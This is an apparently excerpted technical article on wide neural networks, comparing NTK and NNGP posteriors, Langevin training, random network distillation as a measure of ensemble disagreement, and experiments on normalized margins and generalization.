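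The last row is ordinary weight decay. It finds the posterior mean whatever the random initialization, so all members of an ensemble trained this way would make the same predictions.

When all layers train, the penalty works in the same way but with Θ in place of κ, provided that the network still behaves like its linearization. He and colleagues assumed this. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved it. The earlier proofs relied on the training errors shrinking to zero, which the penalty prevents. The new proof instead shows that the gradient of the penalized loss shrinks exponentially. The gap between the network and its linearization is then at most of order 1/√n, up to a power of log n, throughout training. With a penalty of (β/2)|θ − θ_start|² added to the squared-error loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the trained network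 is

f_end(x) = f_start(x) + Θ(x,X) (Θ(X,X) + βI)⁻¹ (Y − f_start(X)).

The penalty strength β plays the role of the noise variance in the Gaussian-process formula. With β = 0.25, the mean at x' is 0.942y/2.25 = 0.419y, compared with 0.487y for the κ posterior with the same noise. Adding noise to the targets as well gives a variance of 0.709, close to the κ posterior's 0.703. Also adding δ gives the Θ posterior, with variance 1.605. The penalty and the noisy targets account for observation noise, but they don't remove the difference between κ and Θ.

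### Networks that start from a chosen function

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also show how to remove the random starting function. Their shifted network computes

f(x,θ) − f(x,θ_start) + m(x),

where m is any function one likes. Before training, the first two terms cancel and the output is m(x). The shift doesn't depend on the trained weights, so Θ is unchanged. In the infinite-width limit, every initialization then ends at the same function, which is the posterior mean for a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and prior mean m.

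With m = 0 and no noise, every shifted network in the example outputs 0.471y at x'. One training run replaces the average over a large ensemble, but it gives no information about the posterior variance. Shifting needs roughly twice the memory because it stores the starting weights, and each prediction requires an extra evaluation of the starting network.

Setting the output weights to zero at the start also makes the initial function zero, but it changes Θ. In the ReLU example, the second term of Θ is proportional to vᵢ², so it disappears, leaving Θ equal to κ. During training, each vᵢ grows only to order 1/√n, which is too little to restore the term in a wide network. All such networks therefore end at 0.609y, the mean of the κ posterior. Two networks with the same architecture, starting function and training data can thus end at different posterior means because their hidden layers learn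 at different rates.

The prior mean m can also come from earlier training. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on one artificial regression task and used the trained network as m for a second task with the same slow variation but different fast variation. This gave lower test error on the second task than training from scratch at every training-set size they tried, and the gain was largest with 20 examples or fewer.

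### Training with added noise

Sample-then-optimize puts all the randomness in at the beginning. Langevin dynamics, a method from statistical physics, adds randomness throughout training, and it can reach the κ posterior while training every layer. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, study gradient descent on

E(θ) = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (T/2σ²)|θ|²,

with independent Gaussian noise added to every weight at every moment. In this equation, σ² is the prior variance of a weight, not the noise in the targets. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise, which gives each weight a variance of 2T per unit of time. The second term of E is weight decay.

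After a long enough time, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to

exp(−E/T) = exp(−Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / 2T) · exp(−|θ|²/2σ²).

The first factor is the likelihood for targets with noise of variance T and the second is the Gaussian prior on the weights, so their product is the Bayesian posterior. This holds at any width because the formula doesn't require a constant kernel. For wide networks, the product gives the κ posterior. The strength of the weight decay determines the prior variance σ². The initialization variance σ₀² doesn't affect it, and the effect of initialization on the network eventually disappears. Sampling from the conditioned prior of the initial networks therefore requires setting σ = σ₀.

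When T is small, training has two phases. At first, the loss is much larger than the noise and the weight decay, so the network follows ordinary gradient descent and approaches the Θ solution in a time that doesn't depend on T. Once the loss has fallen to order T, the noise and the weight decay matter as much as the remaining errors, and the weights begin to wander among settings that almost fit the data. This slow phase has a time constant of σ²/T.

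In the ReLU example with σ = σ₀ = 1 and T = 0.01, the error at x first shrinks like exp(−2t), so it falls by 90% in 1.2 units of time. The slow second phase has a time constant of 100 units. With T = 0.0001, the first phase takes just as long, but the time constant of the second rises to 10,000 units.

Avidan and colleagues explain the change from Θ to κ with a third kernel, which measures how much a correction made s units of time ago still affects the output now. For very recent corrections it equals Θ, but it fades as the noise replaces the old weights. With σ = σ₀ = 1, the correlation between a weight now and its value s units ago, ignoring the influence of the data, is u = exp(−Ts). For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the remaining effect in the ReLU example is

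uκ_u + u² cos θ (1 − θ_u/π),

where θ_u is the angle whose cosine is u cos θ, and κ_u is the arccosine kernel at that angle. The derivative of κ_u with respect to u is cos θ (1 − θ_u/π), so the whole expression is u times the derivative of uκ_u. Integrating it over all past times, with ds = du/(Tu) after reversing the limits, gives

(1/T) ∫₀¹ d(uκ_u) = κ/T.

A small, steady error therefore has a total effect proportional to κ, even though each correction starts out proportional to Θ. Let f now stand for the average output, so that the average error at x is e = y − f(x). At equilibrium, the accumulated corrections give f(x) = e/T, and so f(x) = y/(1 + T). At x', the average output is 0.609y/(1 + T), or 0.603y for T = 0.01. During the slow phase, the average output at x' moves from about 0.471y to this value, and the variance falls from about 0.648 to 0.633.

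The result therefore depends on the order of the limits. Letting T go to zero and then taking training time to infinity gives the Θ solution, whereas taking training time to infinity at a fixed T and then lowering T gives the κ posterior. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) extends this analysis to wide networks that learn features, where the kernels depend on the data.

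Longer training doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. Avidan and colleagues solved their equations numerically for a two-class task with CIFAR-10 photographs and a sigmoid-shaped activation function. With a small initial variance and a large prior variance, accuracy rose by 10% during the slow phase. With a large initial variance and a small prior variance, it was 12% higher at the end of the fast phase than at equilibrium. For ReLU networks, the error at the end of the fast phase and at equilibrium doesn't depend on either variance, but it sometimes changed non-monotonically in between.

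The slow phase also makes Langevin training computationally intensive, and at finite width the wait can be longer than the estimate σ²/T. Hron and colleagues reduced the computation needed by running Langevin dynamics on transformed weights. Their transformation subtracts the posterior mean of the output weights and rescales them, so that the target distribution is close to a standard Gaussian when the network is wide. In their experiments, this produced up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples for the same number of steps. For a residual network with 20 layers, a tenfold gain required the last hidden layer to have at least roughly as many units as there were training examples.

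### Minibatch noise

Ordinary SGD is also noisy, because its batches are random. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks*, which rederives the Langevin result, mentions arguments from various works that SGD with a small learning rate approximately reaches the same equilibrium after long enough training. For a wide network with a constant kernel and squared loss, this claim can't be right in general.

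Each batch moves the weights along a combination of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), which stay fixed in this regime, so minibatch noise never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all of them. Langevin noise acts in every direction, which is how it replaces the starting weights. Minibatch noise also disappears once the network fits every example, because the gradient of each batch is then zero. With a small enough learning rate, SGD ends at the same function as gradient descent on the full training set, so both produce the same distribution of trained functions over random initializations.

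Adding weight decay doesn't make SGD on the last layer sample from the posterior. Weight decay shrinks the part of the output weights perpendicular to the training inputs' features to zero, and SGD noise doesn't act in those directions. In the posterior, that part keeps its full prior variance. When the network learns features, the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) change during training, so successive batches can move the weights in new directions, and this argument no longer rules out that SGD comes close to the posterior.

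## Training one network to copy a random one: what the residual error measures

In the kernel regime, disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble depends on the inputs and the random starting weights, but not on the targets. Researchers can therefore study this disagreement without labeled data by training one random network to copy another.

### Copying a frozen network

Draw a target network g at random and freeze its weights. Then draw a second network u with the same architecture, the predictor, and train it by gradient descent on

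½ Σ (u(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs. After training, the predictor matches the target on these inputs. At other inputs the two usually still differ, and the difference u_end(x) − g(x) is the residual error.

Burda and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2018 as random network distillation, to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program earns a bonus wherever the squared residual is large, which tends to happen in situations unlike those it has met before. The predictor keeps training on the situations the program visits, so the bonus fades as they become familiar. Zanger and colleagues note that the method has also worked in practice for continual learning and for detecting inputs unlike the training data, although it remained unclear what kind of uncertainty the residual measures.

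The target is a fixed function, and the predictor has the same architecture, so it could represent the target exactly. The residual error therefore can't come from noisy targets or too small a predictor. If training reaches zero loss, the error remains only because the target's values on the training inputs don't determine its values on other inputs.

In 2018, Osband and colleagues published randomized prior functions, a closely related method for tasks that have labels. Each member of their ensemble is the sum of a trainable network f and a frozen random network p, and f trains until the sum fits the labels. If every label is zero, f has to learn −p, and f + p is the residual from copying −p. A random network is as likely as its negative, so random network distillation is the special case in which all the labels are zero. Burda and colleagues pointed out this connection.

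### Why the residual doesn't underestimate posterior uncertainty

Suppose that a Bayesian statistician knows the distribution from which g came and observes its values on the training inputs. Among all possible predictions of g(x), the posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error, and that error is the posterior variance. The predictor has access to the same values of g, so on average it can't do better:

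E[(u_end(x) − g(x))²] ≥ E[Var(g(x) | g(X))].

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the observed values, so the right-hand side is also the variance that the statistician would have after observing real targets at the same inputs. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) proved that uncertainty estimates of this kind never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

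For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, the bound at x' is 0.629, the variance of the conditioned prior. It holds however the predictor is trained. Even a predictor that always output zero would satisfy it, with a mean squared residual of 1, but that estimate would be conservative and useless. The bound is informative only when combined with the second result of Ciosek and colleagues, that the uncertainty estimates converge to zero as the amount of data grows. Copying is ordinary supervised learning with noiseless targets, so if the predictor generalizes on this artificial task, the residual shrinks on new inputs that resemble the training inputs.

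The guarantee applies only to the prior that produced the target network, and only if copying that network provides the same kind of information as the real task. Suppose the labels in the real task contain noise of variance 0.25. The posterior variance at the training input x is then 0.20, but the residual there is zero because the predictor was trained on the exact value of g(x). Adding noise of the same variance to the target network's outputs during training restores the bound.

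Class labels cause a similar problem. If we know only that the output at x is positive, its variance is still 0.363, but the residual from copying the exact output is again zero. A bound for Guess and Check with labels would require a predictor that learns from the signs of g alone.

Ciosek and colleagues report that their method outperformed deep ensembles on standard image tasks, both in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and in detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. The bound can't explain this advantage, because it compares the residual only with a Bayesian posterior. A comparison with ensembles requires the exact distribution of the residual.

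### The residual is the difference between two ensemble members

For very wide networks, the training equation gives this distribution. Let ε(x) = u(x) − g(x) be the error at any point in training. The target is frozen, so ε changes at the same rate as u:

dε(x)/dt = −Θ(x,X) ε(X).

This is the equation for ordinary training on targets that are all zero. Its solution at the end of training is

ε_end(x) = ε_start(x) − A(x) ε_start(X), with A(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ as before.

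Suppose the target outputs 0.5 at x and −0.2 at x', while the predictor starts at −0.5 and 0.8. The initial errors are −1 and 1. Training on x raises the predictor's output there by 1 and its output at x' by 0.471, so the error at x' grows from 1 to 1.471. A single copying run can therefore make the predictor worse at an input outside the training set, even though training reduces the mean squared error there on average.

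Now take two members of a deep ensemble, f₁ and f₂, trained on the same real targets Y. Both contain the term A(x)Y, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. If d = f₁ − f₂, then

d_end(x) = d_start(x) − A(x) d_start(X).

This is the same formula as for the residual, and both ε_start and d_start are differences between two independent random networks. The residual therefore has exactly the same distribution as the disagreement between two ensemble members, whatever labels the ensemble trained on, so the experiment needs no labels.

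The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution has mean zero and twice the variance of either draw. Zanger and colleagues prove the corresponding result for functions. At infinite width, the residual is a Gaussian process with mean zero and twice the covariance of a deep ensemble, because the initial error has covariance 2κ instead of κ. Their theorem also covers a target and predictor with different kernels, where the sum of the two kernels replaces 2κ.

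In the two-input example, the mean squared residual is 0 at x and 1.296 at x', twice the ensemble variance of 0.648. The residual at x' has three sources. The observation at x leaves an uncertainty of 0.629 about the target, which no copying method could remove. Gradient descent adds 0.019 because it uses A instead of the optimal rule B, and the predictor's own random start adds the remaining 0.648. This random start is the main reason the residual exceeds Ciosek and colleagues' bound.

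The same formula gives the residual at other angles, again for one hidden layer and a single training input:

| Angle from the training input | Mean squared residual | Half of it (ensemble variance) | Variance of the conditioned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.461 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| 60° | 1.296 | 0.648 | 0.629 |
| 90° | 1.848 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| 120° | 2.014 | 1.007 | 0.988 |
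| 180° | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Before training, the mean squared error is 2 everywhere. At 120 degrees, it rises slightly during training because Θ is negative there while κ is positive, so gradient descent moves the output in the wrong direction on average. An extra training example can therefore increase the residual at some inputs. This doesn't contradict the proof that the residual converges to zero as the dataset keeps growing.

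### A missing factor of two

For networks with a single output, the expected squared residual is twice the ensemble variance. One result by Zanger and colleagues omits the factor of two and gives the quantities as equal, although their proof sketch divides the covariance by two. Their theorem for networks with several outputs includes the factor.

The factor of two is the same at every input, so it doesn't affect how the residual ranks inputs by unfamiliarity. But error bars are 41% too wide if they use the squared residual as the variance without halving it. For wide networks trained this way, the bound still holds after halving, because a deep ensemble's variance is never below that of the conditioned prior.

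In the limit, the average squared residual is proportional to the ensemble variance, so the two rank all inputs identically and neither can be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Ciosek and colleagues found that the residual did better than deep ensembles in practice. That advantage must come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as finite width, different losses or architectures, or differences in how many networks each method averages over.

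### One predictor with many heads

A single squared residual is a very noisy estimate of its expected value. At x', it falls below the posterior variance of 0.629 in 51% of runs, although the average over runs never does. Giving both the target and the predictor K output heads and averaging the K squared residuals reduces this noise and takes less compute than training many pairs of networks. With ten independent heads, the average falls below 0.629 in only 10% of runs.

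Since the heads stay independent at infinite width, Zanger and colleagues can show that half the average squared residual over K heads has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. Both are distributed as the true ensemble variance times a chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom, divided by K. The ensemble needs one extra network because its mean has to be estimated, whereas the residual's mean is known to be zero. One trained network and one frozen network can thus replace K + 1 trained networks for measuring disagreement, but they don't provide the ensemble's average prediction.

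At finite width, the shared hidden layers limit the accuracy of this measure. In the ReLU example before training, as the number of heads grows, the average squared difference at x approaches a value that depends on the two hidden layers. Across random draws of these layers, that value has mean 2 and variance 10/n. At width 100 it is typically off by 16%, however many heads there are. An ensemble of separate networks doesn't have this problem, since each new member has its own hidden layer. With 512 heads, the sampling error is about 6%, and the shared hidden layers add an error of the same size at width 640.

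### A target that produces posterior samples

The initial error has covariance 2κ, and Θ determines how training corrects it, so the residual depends on both kernels, as does the distribution of ordinary trained networks. Zanger and colleagues remove this mismatch by changing the target so that the initial error has covariance Θ.

The new target is the same kind of random function that He and colleagues add to each member of a Bayesian ensemble, with the missing covariance Θ_h. If ψ is a fresh set of random weights with those of the last layer set to zero, the target is

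g̃(x) = ∇u_start(x)·ψ.

Given the predictor's starting weights, g̃ is a linear combination of Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. In the infinite-width limit, its covariance is Θ_h whatever the starting weights are, so g̃ is independent of the predictor's initial function even though it uses the predictor's gradients. The initial error u_start − g̃ is therefore a Gaussian process with covariance κ + Θ_h = Θ.

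After training, the residual therefore has the posterior covariance for a prior with kernel Θ. Its variance at x' is 1.556, with no factor of two, because the initial error has covariance Θ, not 2Θ. The residual is a centered posterior draw, which is a posterior draw minus the posterior mean.

Adding an estimate of the posterior mean to the residual of one head gives a complete posterior sample. If the target at x is 1, for example, the sample at x' is 0.471 plus a residual with variance 1.556. A predictor with K heads gives at most K independent samples. The labels affect only the mean, so the same residuals can be reused with new labels for the same inputs.

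The target is the derivative of the starting network's output in the direction ψ. It takes little compute to evaluate because common machine learning libraries can calculate it without storing the full list of gradients.

The ordinary residual of 1.296 is smaller than 1.556, so copying an ordinary random network underestimates uncertainty under the Θ prior. Other combinations of target and training give other distributions, and the formula for ε_end makes them easy to calculate:

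| Target | Predictor | Mean squared residual at x' | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | Random start, all layers train | 1.296 | Twice the ensemble variance |
| Random network | Random start, only the last layer trains | 1.258 | Twice the variance of the conditioned prior |
| Random network | Shifted to start at zero, all layers train | 0.648 | Ensemble variance |
| Zero everywhere | Random start, only the last layer trains | 0.629 | Variance of the conditioned prior |
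| Gradient-based target g̃ | Random start, all layers train | 1.556 | Variance of the Θ posterior |

### The equivalence in finite networks

Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on two-layer networks with the SiLU activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional Gaussian. They compared an ensemble of 512 networks with a single predictor that had 512 heads. They trained the ensemble to fit the sum of the three coordinates minus twice their product, and the predictor to copy a random target, without using the ensemble's labels. Both methods used gradient descent on the full training set, with a learning rate of 0.1.

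As the networks became wider, the average squared difference between the ensemble's variance and the residual fell sharply. The two measures also became more strongly correlated across the test inputs and closer in scale. The same happened when the researchers compared the modified residual with the variance of a Bayesian ensemble. According to Zanger and colleagues, the trend is visible even at widths used in practice.

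The two methods would differ even at infinite width, because each estimates a variance from about 512 draws. Each estimate is typically off by 6% at a given input, so the two would differ by about 9%. The experiment is good evidence that the derivation describes wide networks and that the ensemble's disagreement doesn't depend on its labels. But it uses only ten training points and one simple task, so it can't show how wide a network must be for a large image dataset.

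The theory also assumes small training steps, full batches and a fixed training set. Exploration in reinforcement learning violates the last assumption because the program keeps collecting new data. Suppose the predictor first learns to copy the target at x, then trains only on x' until it matches the target there. The second round of training changes its output at x, where the mean squared residual rises from 0 to 0.288, so a familiar input can look unfamiliar again. In the kernel regime, training on both inputs together avoids this.

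Zanger and colleagues leave open how well their results hold in networks that learn features. In such networks, the cancellation that makes the labels irrelevant may not occur. Training on real labels can change the hidden layers in ways that copying a random function doesn't, so the two tasks may produce different kernels and therefore different amounts of disagreement.

### What copying can tell us about gradient descent

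The residual's variance alone is a poor test of whether gradient descent samples from the conditioned prior. In the example, the test would have to distinguish a variance of 1.296 from one of 1.258, a 3% difference that takes almost 9,000 independent residuals to detect at two standard errors. The experiment cannot detect the larger difference between the two distributions, a gap of 0.138y between their means, because the residual has mean zero under both.

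Recording the predictor's outputs before training gives a much better test. With one training input,

A = [u_end(x') − u_start(x')] / [u_end(x) − u_start(x)].

A single run on a very wide network therefore gives A = 0.471. The corresponding value for conditioning, B = 0.609, is the slope of the best straight line for predicting g(x') from g(x) across untrained random networks. If A and B differ, so do the two distributions. With N training inputs, A has N entries, so finding them all takes at least N heads or N separate runs. At finite width, A also varies between random starts.

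The same calculation works for real labels, because in the kernel regime A doesn't depend on the targets. Comparing A from copying with A from the real task would therefore show whether the labels changed how the network generalizes.

### Disagreement and error

A residual measures how much two functions that agree on the training set differ elsewhere. It doesn't measure whether either function is right about a real task. Suppose the true values at x and x' are 1 and −5. The average prediction of a wide ensemble at x' is 0.471, with a standard deviation of 0.81, so the true value is almost seven standard deviations away. The residual from copying would have the same distribution if the true value at x' were 0.471.

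In a copying experiment, the prior is correct by construction because the target is drawn from it. On a real task, the prior may be wrong, and more data doesn't necessarily correct for that. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Martingales for Misspecified Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes a simulation in which the posterior never converges to the truth, and links this to the failure of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem in infinite dimensions. For well-behaved models with finitely many parameters, the theorem guarantees that the prior's influence disappears as data accumulate. A small residual on a large dataset therefore shows that networks from this prior make similar predictions, but those predictions may all be wrong.

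Testing the prior itself requires real labels. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10 photographs to compare the NNGP posterior with finite networks trained by gradient descent. They turned the Gaussian process's outputs into class probabilities with a softmax and drew posterior samples numerically. They also tested both methods on photographs with artificial fog and on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

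| Measure | Fully connected, trained | Fully connected, NNGP posterior | Convolutional, trained | Convolutional, NNGP posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Calibration error in heavy fog | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Mean confidence on house numbers | 0.537 | 0.335 | 0.718 | 0.463 |

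The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The trained networks were much more overconfident than the posterior, and Adlam and colleagues conclude that this comes partly from training, not only from the prior. They had tuned the weight variances for the Gaussian process and reused them for the networks, which could have put the networks at a disadvantage. When they tuned all the settings for the networks instead, accuracy improved but the calibration results were broadly similar.

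However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent on the distribution over functions. The posterior prediction averages over many functions, which usually reduces overconfidence by itself, while a trained network is a single function. An ensemble of trained networks would be a fairer comparison.

The Gaussian process with kernel κ had the lowest or joint lowest error on five of eight small regression datasets, compared with a standard Gaussian process and several Bayesian and ensemble methods. Adlam and colleagues found broadly similar results with Θ as the kernel. The difference between κ and Θ may therefore have little effect on average test error, although it is easy to see in the distribution of individual functions.

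## Sampled and trained networks with equal margins

Sampled and trained networks can differ in test accuracy for two reasons. Gradient descent may fit the training labels with larger outputs than random networks usually have, or it may tend to find different functions than sampling does, even when the training outputs are the same. Farhang and colleagues separated these causes by building pairs of networks, one sampled and one trained, with nearly identical outputs on the training set and weights of the same overall size.

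### Margin and weight size

For a two-class network with output f(x) and labels y = ±1, the margin γ on an example is yf(x). It is positive if the network classifies the example correctly, and its size is the output's distance from zero, where the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases changes its raw margins but not its predictions. With L layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every output by c^L, so doubling all the weights of a seven-layer network makes every margin 128 times larger. Doubling the pixel values of an image also doubles its margin. The Frobenius-normalized margin removes both effects:

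normalized margin = γ · (√d₁/‖W₁‖) · … · (√d_L/‖W_L‖) · √d₀/‖x‖.

Here d₀ is the number of input values, dₗ is the number of units in layer l, and ‖Wₗ‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the weights leading into that layer. With standard random weights, ‖Wₗ‖ is close to √dₗ, so each factor is close to 1.

Researchers had reasons to think that normalized margins explain generalization. Google's *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported a strong correlation between normalized margins and test accuracy in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases during training. If larger margins caused better generalization, gradient descent would have a systematic advantage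 over random sampling. But the correlation alone doesn't establish causation, because an easy task could produce both large margins and high accuracy.

### Setting the margin in advance

Ordinary training doesn't control the normalized margin, so Farhang and colleagues developed a procedure that does:

1. Rescale every input to length √d₀, which is 28 for a digit with 784 pixels.
2. Train on the squared error Σ (f(xᵢ) − αᵢyᵢ)², where αᵢ is the desired margin on example i.
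3. After each training step, rescale each layer's weights so that ‖Wₗ‖ = √dₗ.

The first and third steps make every normalizing factor equal to 1, so if the loss reaches zero, the normalized margin on example i is exactly αᵢ. The same method works for ten classes, with a target of αᵢ for the correct output and zero for the others.

For the third step, the researchers used an optimizer called Nero, which is slightly stricter than necessary because it also requires the weights entering each unit to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one.

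### Sampled networks and their trained twins

In the central experiment, Farhang and colleagues used Guess and Check to find a network with fixed Frobenius norms that correctly classified five handwritten digits from two classes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first's outputs on those five images. They made 1,000 pairs at each width and measured the test accuracy of both networks in each pair.

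| Task | Network | Sizes tested | Worst mismatch relative to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 7 fully connected layers | 500 to 7,000 units per layer | 0.0036% |
| Digits 4 and 7 | 7 fully connected layers | 500 to 7,000 units per layer | 0.0025% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 7 fully connected layers | 500 to 7,000 units per layer | 0.0057% |
| Photographs of dogs and ships (CIFAR-10) | 3 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 3 to 320 channels | 0.026% |

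Although the twins had nearly identical margins and weight norms, their average test accuracy differed significantly at some widths. The researchers found this on both the digit tasks and CIFAR-10. They plotted the accuracies but didn't give numerical values. With 1,000 pairs, even a small gap would be statistically significant. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across networks, each average would have a standard error of only 0.3 points, and a one-point gap would be significant.

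To check that the architectures could represent the tasks, the researchers also trained each one on the full training set for 50 epochs. Every digit network reached 100% training accuracy, but the worst CIFAR-10 network reached only 73.8%, so the digit results are easier to interpret.

This experiment shows that the normalized margin doesn't fully determine generalization. It is also a fairly demanding test of the procedures, because it removes any advantage that gradient descent gets from larger margins. Random networks tend to have small margins. In a very wide seven-layer network with standard random weights and plain ReLUs, each of the six hidden layers halves the variance of the output, so the output's standard deviation is 1/8 and a typical normalized margin is about 0.1. Training can target a margin of 1 or more, but here each trained network had to match the margins of its sampled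 counterpart.

### Large margins with poor generalization

Networks with similar margins on the training set can also differ widely in test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two networks with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on the same 500 digits from ten classes, targeting the same margin. They trained one of the networks to fit 1,000 extra digits with random labels as well. On the 500 correctly labeled digits, both networks had normalized margins in a narrow range around 0.63. Test accuracy was 81% for the network trained without the extra digits and 35% for the other.

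Gradient-based training produced both twins, so the experiment doesn't test whether training is better than sampling. It shows that functions with the same margins and much worse accuracy exist, but not that training or sampling would often find one without the random labels.

The same team also tested a more elaborate measure from a 2017 paper by Bartlett and colleagues. This measure normalizes the margin by each layer's spectral norm (the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector) and by the distance of the weights from a reference network. Bartlett and colleagues proved an upper bound on test error that falls as these normalized margins grow.

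Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks on 1,000 digits with either true or random labels. Without weight constraints, the network with true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins, as the theory suggests, even though its target margin was 1 and the target for random labels was 10. They then fixed the weights' Frobenius norms and raised the target for random labels to 100. The network with random labels now had the larger normalized margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network with true labels.

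The reversal shows that the bound was useless here, though it doesn't contradict the theorem. No network can predict more than one in ten random labels correctly, so a valid bound on the error for random labels must be at least 90%. The network trained on true labels had smaller normalized margins, so its bound was even higher, although its actual error was 19%.

### Why equal training outputs leave the rest open

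Farhang and colleagues suggest that the gap between sampled and trained networks with equal margins may come from the implicit biases of sampling and training. A more specific explanation can be derived from the formulas for wide networks, but it is not a finding of their paper.

Let Z be the list of the sampled network's outputs on the training inputs. Given Z, the network's output at a new input x follows the conditioned prior, with mean B(x)Z. Requiring correct labels restricts Z, but once Z is known, this requirement adds no information about the outputs at other inputs. The trained twin starts from its own random initialization and is trained to match Z, as in random network distillation. Its output at x therefore follows the distribution of ordinary trained networks, with mean A(x)Z.

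The twins share only Z. Given Z, their outputs at all other inputs are independent in the infinite-width limit.

Take a training input x labeled + and a second input x' 60 degrees away. Averaged over all positive values of Z, the sampled network gives + at x' more often than its trained twin does, and more layers widen the gap:

| Hidden layers | Sampled network gives + at x' | Trained twin gives + at x' |
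|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The sampled networks are more accurate if the correct label at x' is +, and the trained networks are more accurate if it is −, so the direction of the gap depends on the task.

Individual twins also differ more than the averages show. With one hidden layer, twins give x' different labels 40% of the time, even though their outputs at x are identical. Two sampled networks with the same output at x would also disagree at x' 38% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from the small amount of training data, not from the difference between sampling and training. The situation is similar with five training images, because the match constrains only five outputs and even the smallest digit network in the experiment has about 1.6 million weights.

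This explanation predicts a gap that approaches a constant as the networks get wider, so it can't account for the gap being significant only at some widths. Peleg and Hein later found that, with few training examples, greater width improved generalization for networks trained with SGD but not for randomly sampled ones.

Nero may also have contributed to the gap. It makes the weights entering each unit sum to zero, so only differences between the previous layer's values matter, which greatly changes the prior of a deep ReLU network. If a first-layer unit's values for two images have correlation 0.5, a wide network's outputs after six hidden layers have correlation 0.84 with ordinary random weights but only 0.14 with zero-sum weights. Farhang and colleagues say their sampled networks had fixed Frobenius norms and mention the zero-sum rule only for Nero. If the sampled networks didn't follow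 this rule, the sampled and trained networks came from different priors, and the gap in accuracy isn't purely an effect of gradient descent. Their conclusion about margins would still hold, since any pair with equal margins and different accuracy is a counterexample.

### Margin as a signal-to-noise ratio

Margin may still matter in ordinary training, despite the counterexamples. Farhang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 digits and varied the normalized margin by changing the scale of the initial weights, changing the target margin without fixing the weight norms, or controlling the normalized margin directly. In all three experiments, networks with larger normalized margins had higher test accuracy. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the weight norms, the three curves nearly coincided.

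To explain this, they used the Gaussian-process limit. Suppose that every layer's weights have standard deviation σ times the standard value, and condition the prior on outputs of γ times the labels Y. At a new input, the output is Gaussian with

mean = γC₁

variance = σ²ᴸC₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the mean and variance after conditioning on Y with σ = 1. The mean is the signal from the training labels, and the standard deviation is the noise from the random weights. Their ratio is proportional to γ/σᴸ, which is the margin divided by the scale of the weights.

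In the two-input example with σ = 1, a draw gives x' the label of x with probability 0.78 at a margin of 1 and 0.99 at a margin of 3. Averaging the outputs of nine draws at a margin of 1 keeps the mean at 0.609 but divides the standard deviation by three, so the average also has the correct sign with probability 0.99. In general, the average of m draws at margin γ gives the same predictions as one draw at margin γ√m.

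A larger margin only makes the prediction more certain. If the true label at x' is the opposite of the label at x, raising the margin from 1 to 3 reduces the probability of a correct prediction from 0.22 to 0.01. A larger margin therefore helps on most test inputs only if the posterior mean already has the right sign on them. This is why a large margin doesn't help a network that has learned random labels.

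The paper's formula for κ omits the factor of ½ that each hidden layer should contribute to the kernel with the plain ReLU max(0, z). *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), a thesis on the same model, multiplies the ReLU by √2, which makes the formula correct. The omission changes only the units of the margin. With ordinary random weights and plain ReLUs, a Frobenius-normalized margin of 1 in a five-layer network corresponds to a signal-to-noise parameter of 4.

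### Averaging networks with small margins

The model predicts that averaging many networks with small margins has the same effect as training one network to a large margin. To test this, Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks of width 2,048 to classify the same 1,000 digits as even or odd, with target margins from 0.001 to 10. For each margin, they averaged the outputs of different numbers of networks. They repeated the experiment with draws from the Gaussian process.

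Accuracy rose with both the margin and the number of networks averaged. A single network with a large margin was as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins. The curves for trained networks and Gaussian-process draws had very similar shapes.

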